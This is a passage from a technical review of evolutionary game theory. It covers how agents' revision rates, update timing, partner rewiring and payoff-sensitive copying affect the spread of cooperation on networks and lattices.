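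Group copying does not reliably outcompete the other rules either. Across 16,469 artificial networks of 100 agents, it usually led by only a small margin where it was the most common rule, and on other networks its share could fall well below one third. On large regular networks, the critical r when all three rules are present equals that of the combined rule, which is closer to the critical r for individual copying than to the one for group copying.

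## Mathematical analysis: how often each agent reconsiders

The critical ratios in the previous section assume that all agents reconsider their strategies equally often. The shared rate doesn't affect these ratios, provided that agents revise one at a time and their payoffs are up to date when they revise. But if some agents reconsider more often than others, the critical ratios can rise or fall substantially. In this section, "probability of imitation" means an agent's revision rate, or its chance of revising in a given round. Unless stated otherwise, agents revise by the death-birth rule and play the donation game, with payoffs averaged over neighbours.

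### Why a common rate cancels

Let agent i revise its strategy at random moments, on average λᵢ times per unit of time, and let Λ be the sum of all agents' rates. Agent i is the next to revise with probability λᵢ/Λ. Doubling every rate leaves this probability unchanged, so each sequence of revisions is as likely as before and takes half as long on average. Scaling all the rates equally therefore does not change the chance that cooperators take over.

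The same cancelling shows up in the formula for the critical ratio. Meng and colleagues extended the random-walk method to agents with different rates. The ratio is still t₂/(t₃ − t₁), where the t's are average coalescence times, but each walker now steps at the rate of the agent it is standing on. For two different agents i and j, the time until their walks meet satisfies

t(i, j) = [Λ/N + λᵢ × (average of t(m, j) over i's neighbours m) + λⱼ × (average of t(i, m) over j's neighbours m)] / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

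Doubling every rate doubles both the numerator and the denominator of t(i, j), so its value stays the same. If all rates are equal, λ cancels and the thresholds are the same as in the previous section.

### Slow hubs and fast hubs

Meng and colleagues simulated four kinds of network, each with about 100 agents and an average of six neighbours per agent: a lattice, a small-world network, a network with links placed at random, and a scale-free network, in which a few agents (the hubs) have very many neighbours and most have few. Each run began with a single cooperator, and selection was weak (K = 100). The researchers estimated each takeover probability from ten million runs.

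With equal rates, the scale-free network needed the highest b/c and the lattice the lowest. When each agent revised at a rate of 1/k, the order reversed, and the scale-free network's threshold fell below the average number of neighbours, the threshold given by the simple rule b/c > k. Rates that fell even faster with k, down to 1/k⁴, strengthened the effect. When agents revised at a rate proportional to k, so that hubs reconsidered most often, the scale-free network again needed the highest b/c, by a wider margin than with equal rates.

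Part of the handicap at equal rates arises because the network is finite. When rates are equal, the approximate formula of Meng and colleagues reduces to the one for regular networks, k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), where k is the average number of neighbours and N is replaced by a smaller number. That number is N times the square of the average number of neighbours, divided by the average squared number of neighbours. For example, if 100 agents have six neighbours on average, but the average squared number is 72 instead of the 36 of a regular network, the critical ratio is 7.6, as in a regular network of 50 agents, instead of 6.7. This part of the handicap can disappear in a very large network.

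The effect of unequal rates does not disappear in large networks. There, the threshold lies above or below the average number of neighbours according to the sign of a sum over all links, in which the link between i and j contributes

(kᵢ − kⱼ)(λᵢ − λⱼ)/(λᵢ + λⱼ).

If the better-connected agent at each link revises less often, every term is negative or zero and the threshold falls. On a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, every term is zero, so varying the rates barely changes the threshold. The approximation also matched simulations on two networks of face-to-face contacts, recorded in an office building and a high school.

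### The double star, stage by stage

The reason slow hubs help is easiest to see on the double star, a network of 100 agents. Its two hubs are linked to each other, and each is also linked to 49 outer agents, or leaves, that have no other links. A hub therefore has 50 neighbours and a leaf has one. Meng and colleagues describe the usual route to a takeover on this network in four stages.

First, a cooperator has to occupy a hub. If the lone cooperator starts on a leaf, the hub must copy it before the leaf reconsiders, because a leaf can copy only its hub. The payoffs make this slightly less likely, since the cooperating leaf earns −c and the other leaves earn 0.

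In the second stage, the hub's leaves copy it one after another. The hub may reconsider too soon, while some leaves still defect. Every leaf receives b from the hub, but cooperating leaves lose c and defecting leaves lose nothing, so the defectors have higher payoffs when the hub chooses which leaf to copy.

In the third stage, cooperation spreads to the second hub. The first hub has 49 cooperating leaves and earns 0.98b − c, while the second hub's leaves earn 0. When the second hub reconsiders, the cooperator therefore has the higher payoff if b/c is above 1/0.98, or about 1.02. The same condition applies when the first hub reconsiders, since its leaves earn b − c and the defecting hub earns only 0.02b. In the last stage, the second hub's leaves copy it, and early reconsideration is again a danger.

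So the contest between the hubs favours cooperators at almost any b above c, while contests among the leaves of one hub always favour defectors. A slow hub avoids most of the second kind, because by the time it reconsiders, nearly all its leaves are doing the same thing. Solving the equations for this network gives the following, with the takeover chance calculated for b = 10, c = 1 and K = 100:

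| Revision rate of an agent with k neighbours | Leaves that revise before their hub does | Critical ratio | Chance of takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/k (slow hubs) | 98% | 1.06 | 1.09% |
| Same for everyone | 50% | 2.54 | 1.07% |
| k (fast hubs) | 2% | 27.5 | 0.84% |

The critical ratio differs greatly between the case where hubs reconsider slowly and the case where all agents reconsider at the same rate, but at this benefit the chance of takeover differs only slightly.

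A slow hub also preserves defection if it is a defector. If payoffs had no influence, a strategy starting on a given agent would take over with a probability proportional to k/λ. With slow hubs, this probability would be 49% for a strategy that starts on a hub and 0.02% for one that starts on a leaf, and the average over all starting places would still be 1/N. Slow hubs favour cooperators because a hub surrounded by its own imitators earns nearly b − c if it cooperates and nearly nothing if it defects. With equal rates, a cooperator had on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than a defector. Meng and colleagues found that this difference is more than one if hubs are slow and less than one if they are fast.

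This helps to resolve a contradiction between earlier studies. Simulations that began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors found that scale-free networks support the most cooperators, whereas calculations for a single cooperator found these networks the worst for cooperation. Meng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the simulations' copying rules, under which hubs seldom switch strategies. When they ran the same simulations using the death-birth rule with equal rates, scale-free networks supported fewer cooperators than regular ones.

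### Choosing the rates

Someone who designs a group of autonomous machines could set their revision rates deliberately. Meng and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this, OptUpRat, which searches for the rates that give the lowest critical ratio on a given network. It starts with every rate at 1 and solves the equations for all pairs of agents. From the solution it computes the critical ratio, and then how much the ratio would change if any one agent's rate rose slightly. This second step requires solving another system of the same size for each agent. The algorithm then adjusts all the rates to lower the ratio, and repeats the process until they barely change. It works with the logarithms of the rates to keep the rates from becoming negative, and sets the step size with RMSProp, a standard method for training neural networks.

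On scale-free networks, the search slowed the hubs and generally sped up the poorly connected agents, as the rule of thumb predicts, and the threshold fell far below the lowest value reachable on the lattice. The best rates on the lattice were also unequal, but the gain over equal rates was smaller.

The computation required grows as N⁶ for the exact calculation and as N³ for the approximate formula. In *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) put the limit for calculations of this type on a personal laptop below about 1,000 agents, and the largest population in the literature at about 5,000. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000 agents.

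### Revising in rounds

A common revision rate does matter if agents can revise at the same moment. Suppose agents play in rounds, and after each round every agent revises with probability p, using that round's payoffs. When p is very small, agents in effect revise one at a time, and when p = 1 they all revise together.

The random-walk calculation extends to this case. Two walkers now step in the same round with probability p². Where everyone has k neighbours, and with times counted in rounds, the coalescence times satisfy

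(2p − p²)(tₙ₊₁ − tₙ) + p²(tₙ₊₂ − tₙ₊₁) = N × (chance that an n-step walk ends where it began) − 1.

When p is small, the terms in p² are negligible. All times are then proportional to 1/p, and p cancels from the critical ratio as before. When p is 1, the equation gives t₂ = N − 1 and t₃ − t₁ = −1, so the critical ratio is 1 − N, as for pairwise comparison, and no benefit is large enough. For a very large network with six neighbours per agent and few short loops, the thresholds are:

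| Chance of revising each round, p | Critical ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 25 |
| 1 | never |

The reason is that an agent copying a cooperator ends up next to one only if the cooperator keeps its strategy in that round. If everyone revises at once, the cooperator is also copying somebody else and may stop cooperating.

All this applies to weak selection. When agents strictly copy the highest earner, simultaneous revision can instead keep cooperators alive. The first major dispute over Nowak and May's lattice model was about this effect. In 1993, Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, repeated one of the model's simulations on a lattice of 99 by 99 squares, with a single defector in the middle of a population of cooperators. When all squares revised together, they saw the same shifting symmetrical patterns as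 Nowak and May. They then let the squares revise one at a time, at random, with the same average number of revisions per square. Within about a hundred generations, every square was a defector.

Huberman and Glance concluded that the survival of cooperators resulted from the simulation method. They argued that most social settings have no global clock that makes everyone act at once.

Counting neighbours shows how the timing of revisions can matter so much. In May's version of the game, each square also plays against itself, and here T is between 1.8 and 2, so defectors lose ground along straight edges and gain it at corners. If all squares revise together, the whole row of defectors along an edge turns cooperative, and the border moves forward and stays straight. If only one of them revises, it becomes a lone cooperator sticking out of the line. The defectors on either side of it now each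 touch four cooperators and score 4T, which is at least 7.2, while no neighbouring cooperator scores more than 7. When the lone cooperator next revises, it turns back into a defector. Cooperators therefore stop gaining ground along edges, but defectors still gain it at corners.

According to *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (Saif and Gade, 2009), Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied that cooperators also survive one-at-a-time revision for some values of T, and that the two schedules lead to different outcomes only when T is between 1.8 and 2. They also defended simultaneous revision as realistic for many biological populations, in which a phase of interaction precedes a phase of reproduction.

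Saif and Gade then studied cases between the two extremes. Every square copied its highest-scoring neighbour with probability p in each round, and 70% of the squares began as cooperators. Their results agreed with the reply, since p affected the outcome only for T between 1.8 and 2. They estimated that at T = 1.83, cooperators survive on a very large lattice only if p is above about 0.868, so they eventually disappear if as few as 15% of the squares don't reconsider in each round.

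The long-run share of cooperators jumps at this threshold, from zero just below it to a substantial share just above it. Slightly below the threshold, cooperators and defectors can coexist for a very long time before cooperation suddenly collapses. On 60 by 60 lattices, cooperators still died out at p = 0.8925 and survived at 0.905, so the threshold is a little higher on small lattices. Starting with anything from 10% to 50% defectors led to the same final state.

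Most of this sensitivity comes from strict copying. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that strict simultaneous copying produces frozen or blinking patterns, which cannot occur when agents revise one at a time in random order. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) finds that the two schedules give nearly identical outcomes when agents may copy any better-paid neighbour, not just the best-paid one. It also cites work on the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma in which cooperating is the best reply to a defector. In that game, revising one at a time sometimes helped cooperators and sometimes hurt them.

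*Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) calls it common wisdom that timing makes no fundamental difference in games on networks. That seems too strong as a general statement, given the weak-selection table above and the results at T = 1.83. Grilo and Correia, in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, argue that testing only the two extremes of simultaneity is not enough and that models should include intermediate levels.

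The weak-selection effect depends on the network. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (Chen, Chen and Fu, 2026) analyses agents who play with partners similar to themselves but copy successful agents from the whole population. Under weak selection, one-at-a-time and simultaneous revision lead to consistent conditions for cooperation once the rate of random switching is adjusted. Agents in that model do not copy their neighbours in particular, so it makes no difference whether a neighbour revises in the same round.

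### Payoffs that build up between revisions

The cancelling also fails if an agent's score is the running total of what it has earned since its last change. Agents that revise half as often then play twice as many games between revisions, so the payoff gaps are about twice as large. Suppose one agent earns 0.1 more per game than another, and the noise is K = 0.5. Under the logistic formula, the poorer agent copies the richer one with probability 55% if it compares after one game, 88% after ten games and 99.995% after fifty. Lowering a revision rate shared by all agents thus has much the same effect as lowering K, making their choices follow payoffs more strictly. If agents averaged their payoffs per game instead, waiting longer would only reduce the effect of luck on their scores.

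Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, simulated a model of this kind. At each step, a random agent plays one game with a random neighbour with probability ω. Otherwise, it compares its total payoff with a random neighbour's and may copy that neighbour's strategy. An agent that copies resets its total to zero, even if the neighbour had the same strategy. On average, an agent initiates ω/(1 − ω) games between comparisons, or one game at ω = 0.5 and nine at ω = 0.9.

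Cooperators did best at intermediate values of ω. Their share was highest at about 0.5 on lattices, or one game started per comparison, and at about 0.25 on scale-free networks, or one game per three comparisons. If agents almost never play, payoffs have no influence. When ω is close to 1, agents with large payoff totals hardly ever copy anyone, so they keep playing and their totals grow further. These agents form a nearly fixed background, and the starting arrangement of cooperators has lasting effects.

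On a scale-free network, the agents with high total payoffs are the hubs, which play more games than others. On a lattice, they are whichever agents happened to play more games early on. When games were rare, scale-free networks supported more cooperators than lattices did, but the difference almost vanished as games became frequent. Unlike the slow hubs of Meng and colleagues, these hubs reconsider as often as everyone else, but their high totals make them unlikely to copy others.

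Whether agents sum or average their payoffs can also decide the outcome alone. Maciejewski and colleagues analysed a large star under weak selection, with each agent comparing itself with one neighbour. Selection favours cooperators when b/c is above 3 if agents sum their payoffs, but never if they average them. With averaging, a cooperating leaf still loses c but adds only b divided by the number of leaves to the hub's payoff, so for nearly every agent in the population, cooperating provides a much smaller benefit for the same c.

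Huberman and Glance had found a related effect on their lattice. More cooperators survived when players revised their strategies one at a time but judged their neighbours by out-of-date scores, and the number of survivors increased with the delay.

### Fixed clocks and other assumptions

Meng and colleagues give each agent a constant revision rate, which depends neither on how well the agent is doing nor on what its neighbours have just done. People may well reconsider more often after a bad result, and human activity tends to come in bursts separated by long pauses. Either pattern would break the link between a fixed rate and a coalescence time. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that people differ widely in how fast they make decisions, which supports unequal rates. But the benefit for cooperators depends on well-connected people being slower, which this evidence does not show.

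Agents also cannot choose their own rates. Meng and colleagues let new strategies keep appearing on a scale-free network of 50 agents and found that agents earned more over the long run when hubs reconsidered slowly than when everyone reconsidered equally often. This result compares whole populations, so it doesn't show whether a single hub would earn more by reconsidering more often while the others stayed slow, which would matter to agents who could choose their own rates.

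The calculations also assume that each agent has played all its neighbours since the last revision, and that the revising agent can see how well those neighbours did. A hub with hundreds of neighbours may not have time to play them all. Maciejewski and colleagues point out that if everyone must play every neighbour, hubs play far more games per unit of time than other agents do.

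## Mathematical models: copying when agents can also change partners

When only strategies change, a revision rate shared by all agents does not affect the critical ratio. In many populations the network changes too, as when people drop friends who exploit them or firms switch suppliers. The outcome then depends on how fast agents change links relative to how fast they copy strategies. If links change fast enough, a defector may lose its neighbours before they copy it.

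In this section, "probability of imitation" means the chance that the next event in the population is a copying event rather than a change of link.

### The founding model

The standard model comes from *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006). In its hardest case, 1,000 agents with 30 neighbours on average play the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and each agent adds up the payoffs from all its games. Each step is a copying event with probability 1/(1 + W) and a link event otherwise, so W is the average number of link events per copying event. Copying follows the pairwise comparison rule, usually at K = 200.

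A link event involves one link and the two agents it joins. Two cooperators keep their link. If a cooperator is linked to a defector, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to stay. The logistic formula gives the cooperator's chance of winning, which rises with its payoff minus the defector's. If the cooperator wins, it moves the link to a random neighbour of the defector, so the defector loses a link. If both agents are defectors, both want to leave, and the formula gives each one's chance of moving the link elsewhere. The total number of links never changes, and no agent can lose its last link.

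All runs began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. With no link events (W = 0), defectors won, as in a well-mixed population. On a fixed network under weak selection, no b/c is high enough to favour cooperators with this copying rule. Once W passed about 4, where one event in five is a copying event, cooperators eliminated the defectors. The critical W rose with the strength of selection and with the number of neighbours, which the researchers varied from 10 to 40.

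Links were distributed most unequally near the critical W, where the few surviving cooperators attracted so many links that they became hubs. At higher W, more cooperators survived and competed for the same links.

### One defector among cooperators

A small example shows why the speeds of copying and partner switching matter. In a large network of cooperators with four neighbours each and no short loops, one agent becomes a defector. With b = 2 and c = 1, the defector earns 8. Each of its neighbours earns 2, because it receives 2 from each of three cooperators and pays 1 for each of its four neighbours. Then either three neighbours copy the defector or three move their links away from it.

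| | Payoffs of defectors | Cooperators linked to a defector | Payoff of each of these cooperators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| After three copying events | 2, 6, 6, 6 | 10 | 2 |
| After three link changes | 2 | 1 | 3 to 5 |

The original defector ends up with a payoff of 2 in both cases. After the copying events, there are also three new defectors, each earning 6 from other cooperators. After the link changes, there are no new defectors, and the original defector's one remaining neighbour earns more than the defector because it has gained at least one of the moved links. At K = 0.5, the defector would now copy this neighbour at least 88% of the time when it reconsiders, whereas at the start it would almost never have copied a cooperator.

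The example assumes that cooperators can cut their links. In the model of Santos and colleagues, when two linked agents disagree about keeping their link, the one with the higher payoff usually decides. At K = 0.5, a cooperator with a payoff of 2 would prevail over a defector with a payoff of 8 only about six times in a million, so the defector would almost always keep the link. At K = 200, the cooperator would prevail 49% of the time. This is one reason the critical W rises when selection is stronger.

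At K = 200, however, a payoff gap of 1 hardly affects copying either, so something other than payoffs must be helping cooperators, namely the number of links each agent has. A defector reconsiders its strategy as often as anyone else, but the fewer links it has, the less often others consider copying it. If it has half as many links as its neighbours, they copy it about half as often as it copies them.

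The speed ratio W determines how quickly the defector loses those links. The chance that a neighbour looks at the defector through a given link is 1/(kN) in a copying event, and the chance of picking that link in a link event is 2/(kN) if all links are equally likely. Either event succeeds about half the time, so the defector loses about 2W links for each time a neighbour copies it. With 30 neighbours and W = 4, a more exact calculation gives about seven links. A defector with four neighbours would be nearly isolated by then, but one with 30 would still have more than three quarters of its links. Well-connected populations therefore need faster link changes for cooperators to survive.

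### A threshold or a middle range

According to Santos and colleagues, faster link changes make it easier for cooperators to win, but other studies found that cooperators do best at medium speeds. Li, Zhou and Su (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Temporal Networks*, used real and artificial data to study networks whose links come and go for reasons outside the agents' control. Changing networks generally supported more cooperation than fixed ones, but an intermediate amount of change worked best, and bursts of activity hurt cooperators. These agents cannot choose whom to leave, so faster change does not single out defectors.

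Even when agents do choose, the answer can depend on who copies whom. Takesue (2017), in *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma*, simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 agents, eight neighbours on average and K = 1. Only links between two defectors could change: one of the two dropped the other and linked to a random agent. Cooperators therefore tended to collect links. Takesue compared three versions of copying:

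| Who may copy | Effect of more frequent link changes |
| --- | --- |
| A random agent copies a random neighbour (the usual rule) | Helps cooperators, even when link changes are rare |
| A random neighbour copies the random agent | At T = 1.05, helps up to a point and then hurts; at T = 1.3, does not help |
| The model picks a random link, and chance decides which end may copy | At T = 1.3, helps except at extremely high frequencies |

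The three versions gave the same results on a fixed network where all agents had the same number of neighbours. They diverge once cooperators have more links than defectors, because a random neighbour is more likely to be a well-connected agent. Under the usual rule, agents copy that neighbour, so cooperators spread. When the neighbour does the copying, cooperators are more often the ones who switch. Takesue then removed the influence of payoffs. A small share of link changes was enough for cooperators to take over under the usual rule, while the reversed rule suppressed them and the link-based rule favoured neither side. Part of the advantage that Santos and colleagues found therefore probably comes from how their model picks agents, as Takesue also infers.

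In *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks*, Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022) tried to reconcile the two camps. Their general framework, CANDY, has one equation for the chance that each link exists and one for the chance that each agent cooperates. Researchers can plug in any rule for links and any rule for copying, and compare the results.

In their main simulations, 20 agents, 15 of them cooperators at first, play a donation game with b = 100 and c = 50. In each round the model picks a random pair and lets one of the two decide about their link. It links to a cooperator and breaks with a defector. The researchers varied the ratio of link speed to copying speed and measured payoffs after 950 rounds, enough to review each pair about five times. The outcome depended on the copying rule and the starting network:

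| Copying rule | Starting network | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy a neighbour who earns more | Most networks | Mass defection below a ratio of about 10, some cooperation above it |
| Copy a neighbour who earns more | Cooperators all linked to one another, defectors isolated | Cooperation lowest at middle ratios |
| Defect if more than 20% of neighbours defect | Most networks | Heavy defection at low ratios, more cooperation at high ones |
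| Defect only if most neighbours defect | All networks tested | Cooperation at every ratio |
| Pairwise comparison, K = 1 | All networks tested | Cooperation at every ratio |

The dip at middle ratios occurs because defectors have time to collect links and cooperators then have time to copy defectors. A defector that has just linked to its first cooperator earns 100, while the cooperators in the tightly linked group earn about 700, so if copying is fast, the defector soon becomes a cooperator. If copying is slower, the defector has time to collect more links. Once the links settle, on average a defector has 7.5 cooperating neighbours and earns 750, while a cooperator has 2.5 defecting neighbours and earns 575, so cooperators start copying defectors. If copying is slower still, the run ends before many cooperators have switched.

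The limited length of the run also explains the threshold near 10. At that ratio, only about half of the possible copying had taken place when the researchers measured the result. With unlimited time, they write, the threshold disappears, and the copying rule and the starting network determine which side wins. *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) simulates agents that learn how to rewire. Under a moderate limit on rewiring, cooperation fell sharply and recovered only after about 10,000 rounds, so a shorter simulation would have shown a collapse.

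This only partly reconciles the results. Santos and colleagues ran their simulations until one strategy had taken over or 100 million generations had passed, so lack of time cannot explain their threshold. Bara and colleagues found a middle range that is worst for cooperators, not best. Takesue's comparison is more direct evidence on that point, since only the direction of copying differed. The direction of copying may also explain a contrast in the table above. With payoffs in steps of 50 and K = 1, pairwise comparison follows payoffs almost as strictly as copying a neighbour who earns more. But the pairwise rule picks an agent and then a neighbour, which favours well-connected cooperators, whereas the other rule picks a link. Bara and colleagues themselves point to the large number of cooperators at the start. Short runs are also relevant to human experiments with changeable links, which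 typically last only tens of rounds.

### When links settle before anyone copies

If links change much faster than strategies, the network reaches a steady state between copying events, and the outcome can be calculated. In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak let links form and break at rates that depend on the types of the two agents. In the steady state, some fraction of the possible links between cooperators exists, and usually a smaller fraction of those between cooperators and defectors. Multiplying each payoff by the fraction for that pair of types gives a new game, and strategies spread as they would in a well-mixed population playing that game.

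Let r be 1 minus the second fraction divided by the first. If r exceeds c/b, cooperation can hold its ground, and cooperators take over almost surely if their initial share is above

(1 − r)c / [r(b − c)].

In one example with b = 1 and c = 0.5, links between cooperators exist 62% of the time and links between a cooperator and a defector 17% of the time, so r is 0.73 and cooperators need to start with a little over a third of the population. Starting from half, they almost always won, whereas on a fixed network linking everyone to everyone they had practically no chance. In simulations with 100 agents, the results differed from both the fast-link and fixed-link extremes only over about a tenfold range of the speed ratio. Inside that range, researchers rely on simulations or approximate equations, such as the master equations in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive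 networks* (Lee, Malik and Mucha, 2017).

### The 2026 model with degrees of cooperation

Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, extend the fast-link case to agents who can cooperate to any degree. Agent i has a level xᵢ between 0 (always defect) and 1 (always cooperate), and its link to agent j has a strength aᵢⱼ. These change according to

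dxᵢ/dt = [sum over j of pᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)] / [sum over j of aᵢⱼ]

daᵢⱼ/dt = [(xᵢ + xⱼ)/2 − aᵢⱼ] / τ.

Here pᵢⱼ is the logistic probability of copying. Agents move gradually towards their neighbours' cooperation levels, and faster towards those of neighbours with higher payoffs. When τ is very small, each link quickly reaches strength (xᵢ + xⱼ)/2, which is 1 between two full cooperators, 1/2 between a cooperator and a defector, and 0 between two defectors.

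For a very large population, the researchers replace individual agents with a density μ(x), the share of agents at each level. It obeys

∂μ/∂t + ∂(μV)/∂x = 0, where V(x) = [∫ (y² − x²) p(x, y) μ(y) dy] / (x + m)

and m is the average level of cooperation. V is the speed at which agents at level x change their level. This is a mean-field model, meaning that each agent responds to the whole distribution and not to particular neighbours.

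Whether cooperation grows depends mostly on who earns more. With links at their settled strength, the payoff of agent j minus that of agent i is proportional to

(xⱼ − xᵢ) × [(b − c)m − c(xᵢ + xⱼ)].

The more cooperative agent earns more if the square bracket is positive. When everyone is near the same level, xᵢ + xⱼ is about 2m, so the condition becomes b > 3c. When the population consists of full cooperators and full defectors, the bracket is positive if the share of cooperators exceeds c/(b − c).

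Russell and colleagues prove that for such a starting population, the average level of cooperation never falls if b is at least 3c and the cooperators' initial share lies between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c). With b = 5c, that range is 25% to 75%. The upper limit appears to serve only to simplify the proof. When b is at least 3c, the bracket stays positive without it because the initial cooperators remain the more cooperative group.

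The formula of Pacheco and colleagues gives the same lower limit for these link strengths. But if agents could only cooperate or defect, b > 2c would be enough. The requirement is higher because agents can also cooperate partially, and a slightly less cooperative agent can still profit.

Link changes can increase cooperation even when copying ignores payoffs. If a share w of the population starts as full cooperators, everyone ends at a cooperation level of √(w(1 + w)/2). For w = 0.5 this is 0.61, compared with 0.5 on a network with equal links between everyone. The level is higher because agents move more towards those they have stronger links with. Stricter copying then raises the final level towards 1 if b is above 3c and w is strictly between 0 and 1. In the paper's simulations with b below 3c, stricter copying lowered the final level.

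Cooperators do not persist alongside defectors in this version because everyone converges to the same level of cooperation. To keep agents' levels spread out, Russell and colleagues add small random changes to each one. In simulations with b = 3c, agents then gathered around 0.8 however strictly copying followed payoffs, while on the fixed network they gathered near 0. The proof that a steady distribution exists requires random changes with a variance above 4 per unit of time, whereas the simulations used 0.01. A variance of 4 would scatter agents over the whole range from 0 to 1 within about a quarter of a time unit, so the proof covers only populations in which copying hardly matters.

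The equations also assume that links adjust instantly, so they cannot be used to find the speed of adjustment at which cooperation begins to fail. They do not limit how many partners an agent can have.

### Costs, mistakes and unwanted partners

In most of these models, changing partners costs nothing, but real agents may lose income while they search or need to invest in a new relationship. *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks* (Khoo, Fu and Pauls, 2016) places agents in geographic space and adds a one-time cost for each long-distance link, while nearby links are free. Over a wide range of conditions, a preference for searching globally still evolved together with cooperation. However, a one-time cost matters less the longer a link lasts, so a cost for every change would most affect the fast rewiring that cooperators need.

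The models of Santos and colleagues and of Bara and colleagues also assume that agents know for certain whether a partner cooperates. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, relax this assumption by giving each type of link its own probability of breaking, so that agents sometimes keep bad links and lose good ones. If links change fast, cooperation can hold only if links between a cooperator and a defector are sufficiently more likely to break than links between cooperators. In the donation game, they must be more than b/(b − c) times as likely to break.

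This gives a rough idea of how many mistakes cooperation can survive. Suppose one of two linked agents, chosen at random, breaks the link if it takes the other for a defector, and agents misjudge partners with probability e. A link between cooperators then breaks with probability e. A link between a cooperator and a defector breaks with probability 1 − e if the cooperator decides and e if the defector does, or one half on average. Cooperation can therefore hold only if e is below (b − c)/(2b), which is 25% when b = 2c and 10% when b = 1.25c. Mistakes below the limit still raise the initial share of cooperators needed. With b = 2c, that share is 25% if agents misjudge one partner in ten, and 67% if they misjudge one in five.

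Agents in the founding model also cannot refuse a new link, so a defector that has left another defector can attach itself to a cooperator. All agents react to bad partners at the same speed. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, let this speed evolve and found an arms race in which cooperators and defectors compete to adjust their links faster. A population's speed ratio may therefore be a result of this competition as well as a cause of its outcome.

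## Computer simulation: how strictly copying follows payoffs

The weak-selection formulas describe agents who are almost indifferent to payoffs. Most of what researchers know about agents who follow payoffs comes from simulation. In this section, "probability of imitation" means the chance that an agent copies a neighbour given both agents' payoffs, which depends on the noise K, except in the last two parts, where it means the share of revisions in which agents use a different copying rule. All agents revise equally often, and the links never change. Unless stated otherwise, the game is the weak prisoner's dilemma and agents add up their payoffs over all neighbours.

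### One run, step by step

The usual setting is a square lattice with four neighbours per agent. Programmers join the left edge to the right edge and the top to the bottom, so that no agent sits on a border. The program gives each agent a strategy by coin toss and then repeats a short routine:

1. Pick a random agent, and then one of its neighbours at random.
2. Add up what each of the two earns from games with its own four neighbours.
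3. Let the agent copy the neighbour with the probability given by the logistic formula.

Suppose T = 1.05 and K = 0.4, and the program picks a defector with two cooperating neighbours to revise and a cooperator with three as the player it may copy. The defector earns 2.10 and the cooperator 3, so the defector switches with a probability of 90%. If the program had picked the cooperator to revise instead, the cooperator would have switched with a probability of 10%.

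N repetitions make one round, in which each agent revises once on average. The early rounds reflect the random start, so researchers discard them and average the share of cooperators over later ones. Zhang, Sun and Wang (2013), in *Noise induced enhancement of network reciprocity in social dilemmas*, simulated lattices of 10,000 agents for 200,000 rounds, averaged over the last 10,000, and repeated each setting 40 times. The procedure has hardly changed since. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) uses it on a 200 by 200 lattice at K = 0.1, with eight strategies instead of two and a small chance that an agent picks a strategy at random.

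Stopping a simulation too early can spoil the result. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, criticise an earlier survey of lattice games that stopped after 48 rounds on a 51 by 51 lattice. They found that lattices of about this size need well over 1,000 rounds to settle, and they used 10,000.

The other mistake is using too small a lattice, which matters most when cooperators are close to extinction. If 1% of 10,000 agents cooperate, they may live in only a few clusters, and chance can remove them all. Copying cannot bring them back, so the simulation ends in extinction at a temptation where cooperators would survive on a larger lattice. Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki report in *Cooperation in noisy case* that at low noise the variance grows roughly as one over the square of the cooperators' share, so it is four times larger at a share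 of 1% than at 2%. Near extinction they therefore used up to four million agents and averaged over up to a million rounds.

### Scattered colonies

*Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1998) applied logistic copying to Nowak and May's model, on lattices of 200 to 1,000 agents on a side. Each agent played its four neighbours and itself, which gave every cooperator an extra payoff of 1.

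In the simulations with K = 0.5, cooperators took over completely when T was below 1.2687, died out when it was above 1.6644, and coexisted with defectors in between. At K = 0.1, the upper threshold rose to 1.8472.

Defectors disappear at low T because their neighbours copy them, which lowers their payoffs. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4T, more than anyone else, so a neighbour soon copies it. Each of the two defectors then has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T, while the cooperators beside them earn 4. If T is below 4/3, one of the two soon switches back to cooperating. This leaves a small group of defectors that moves randomly over the lattice. When two groups meet they can merge, and occasionally a group dies out.

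Near the upper threshold the pattern is reversed, and cooperators survive in scattered colonies that drift, change shape, split, merge and sometimes vanish. Their share follows a power law. It is proportional to the distance between T and the threshold, raised to a fixed exponent that Szabó and Tőke estimated at 0.56 for K = 0.1 and 0.59 for K = 0.5. With an exponent of about 0.58, the share falls by a third each time this distance halves. The share declines continuously to zero, and the decline gets steeper as T nears the threshold.

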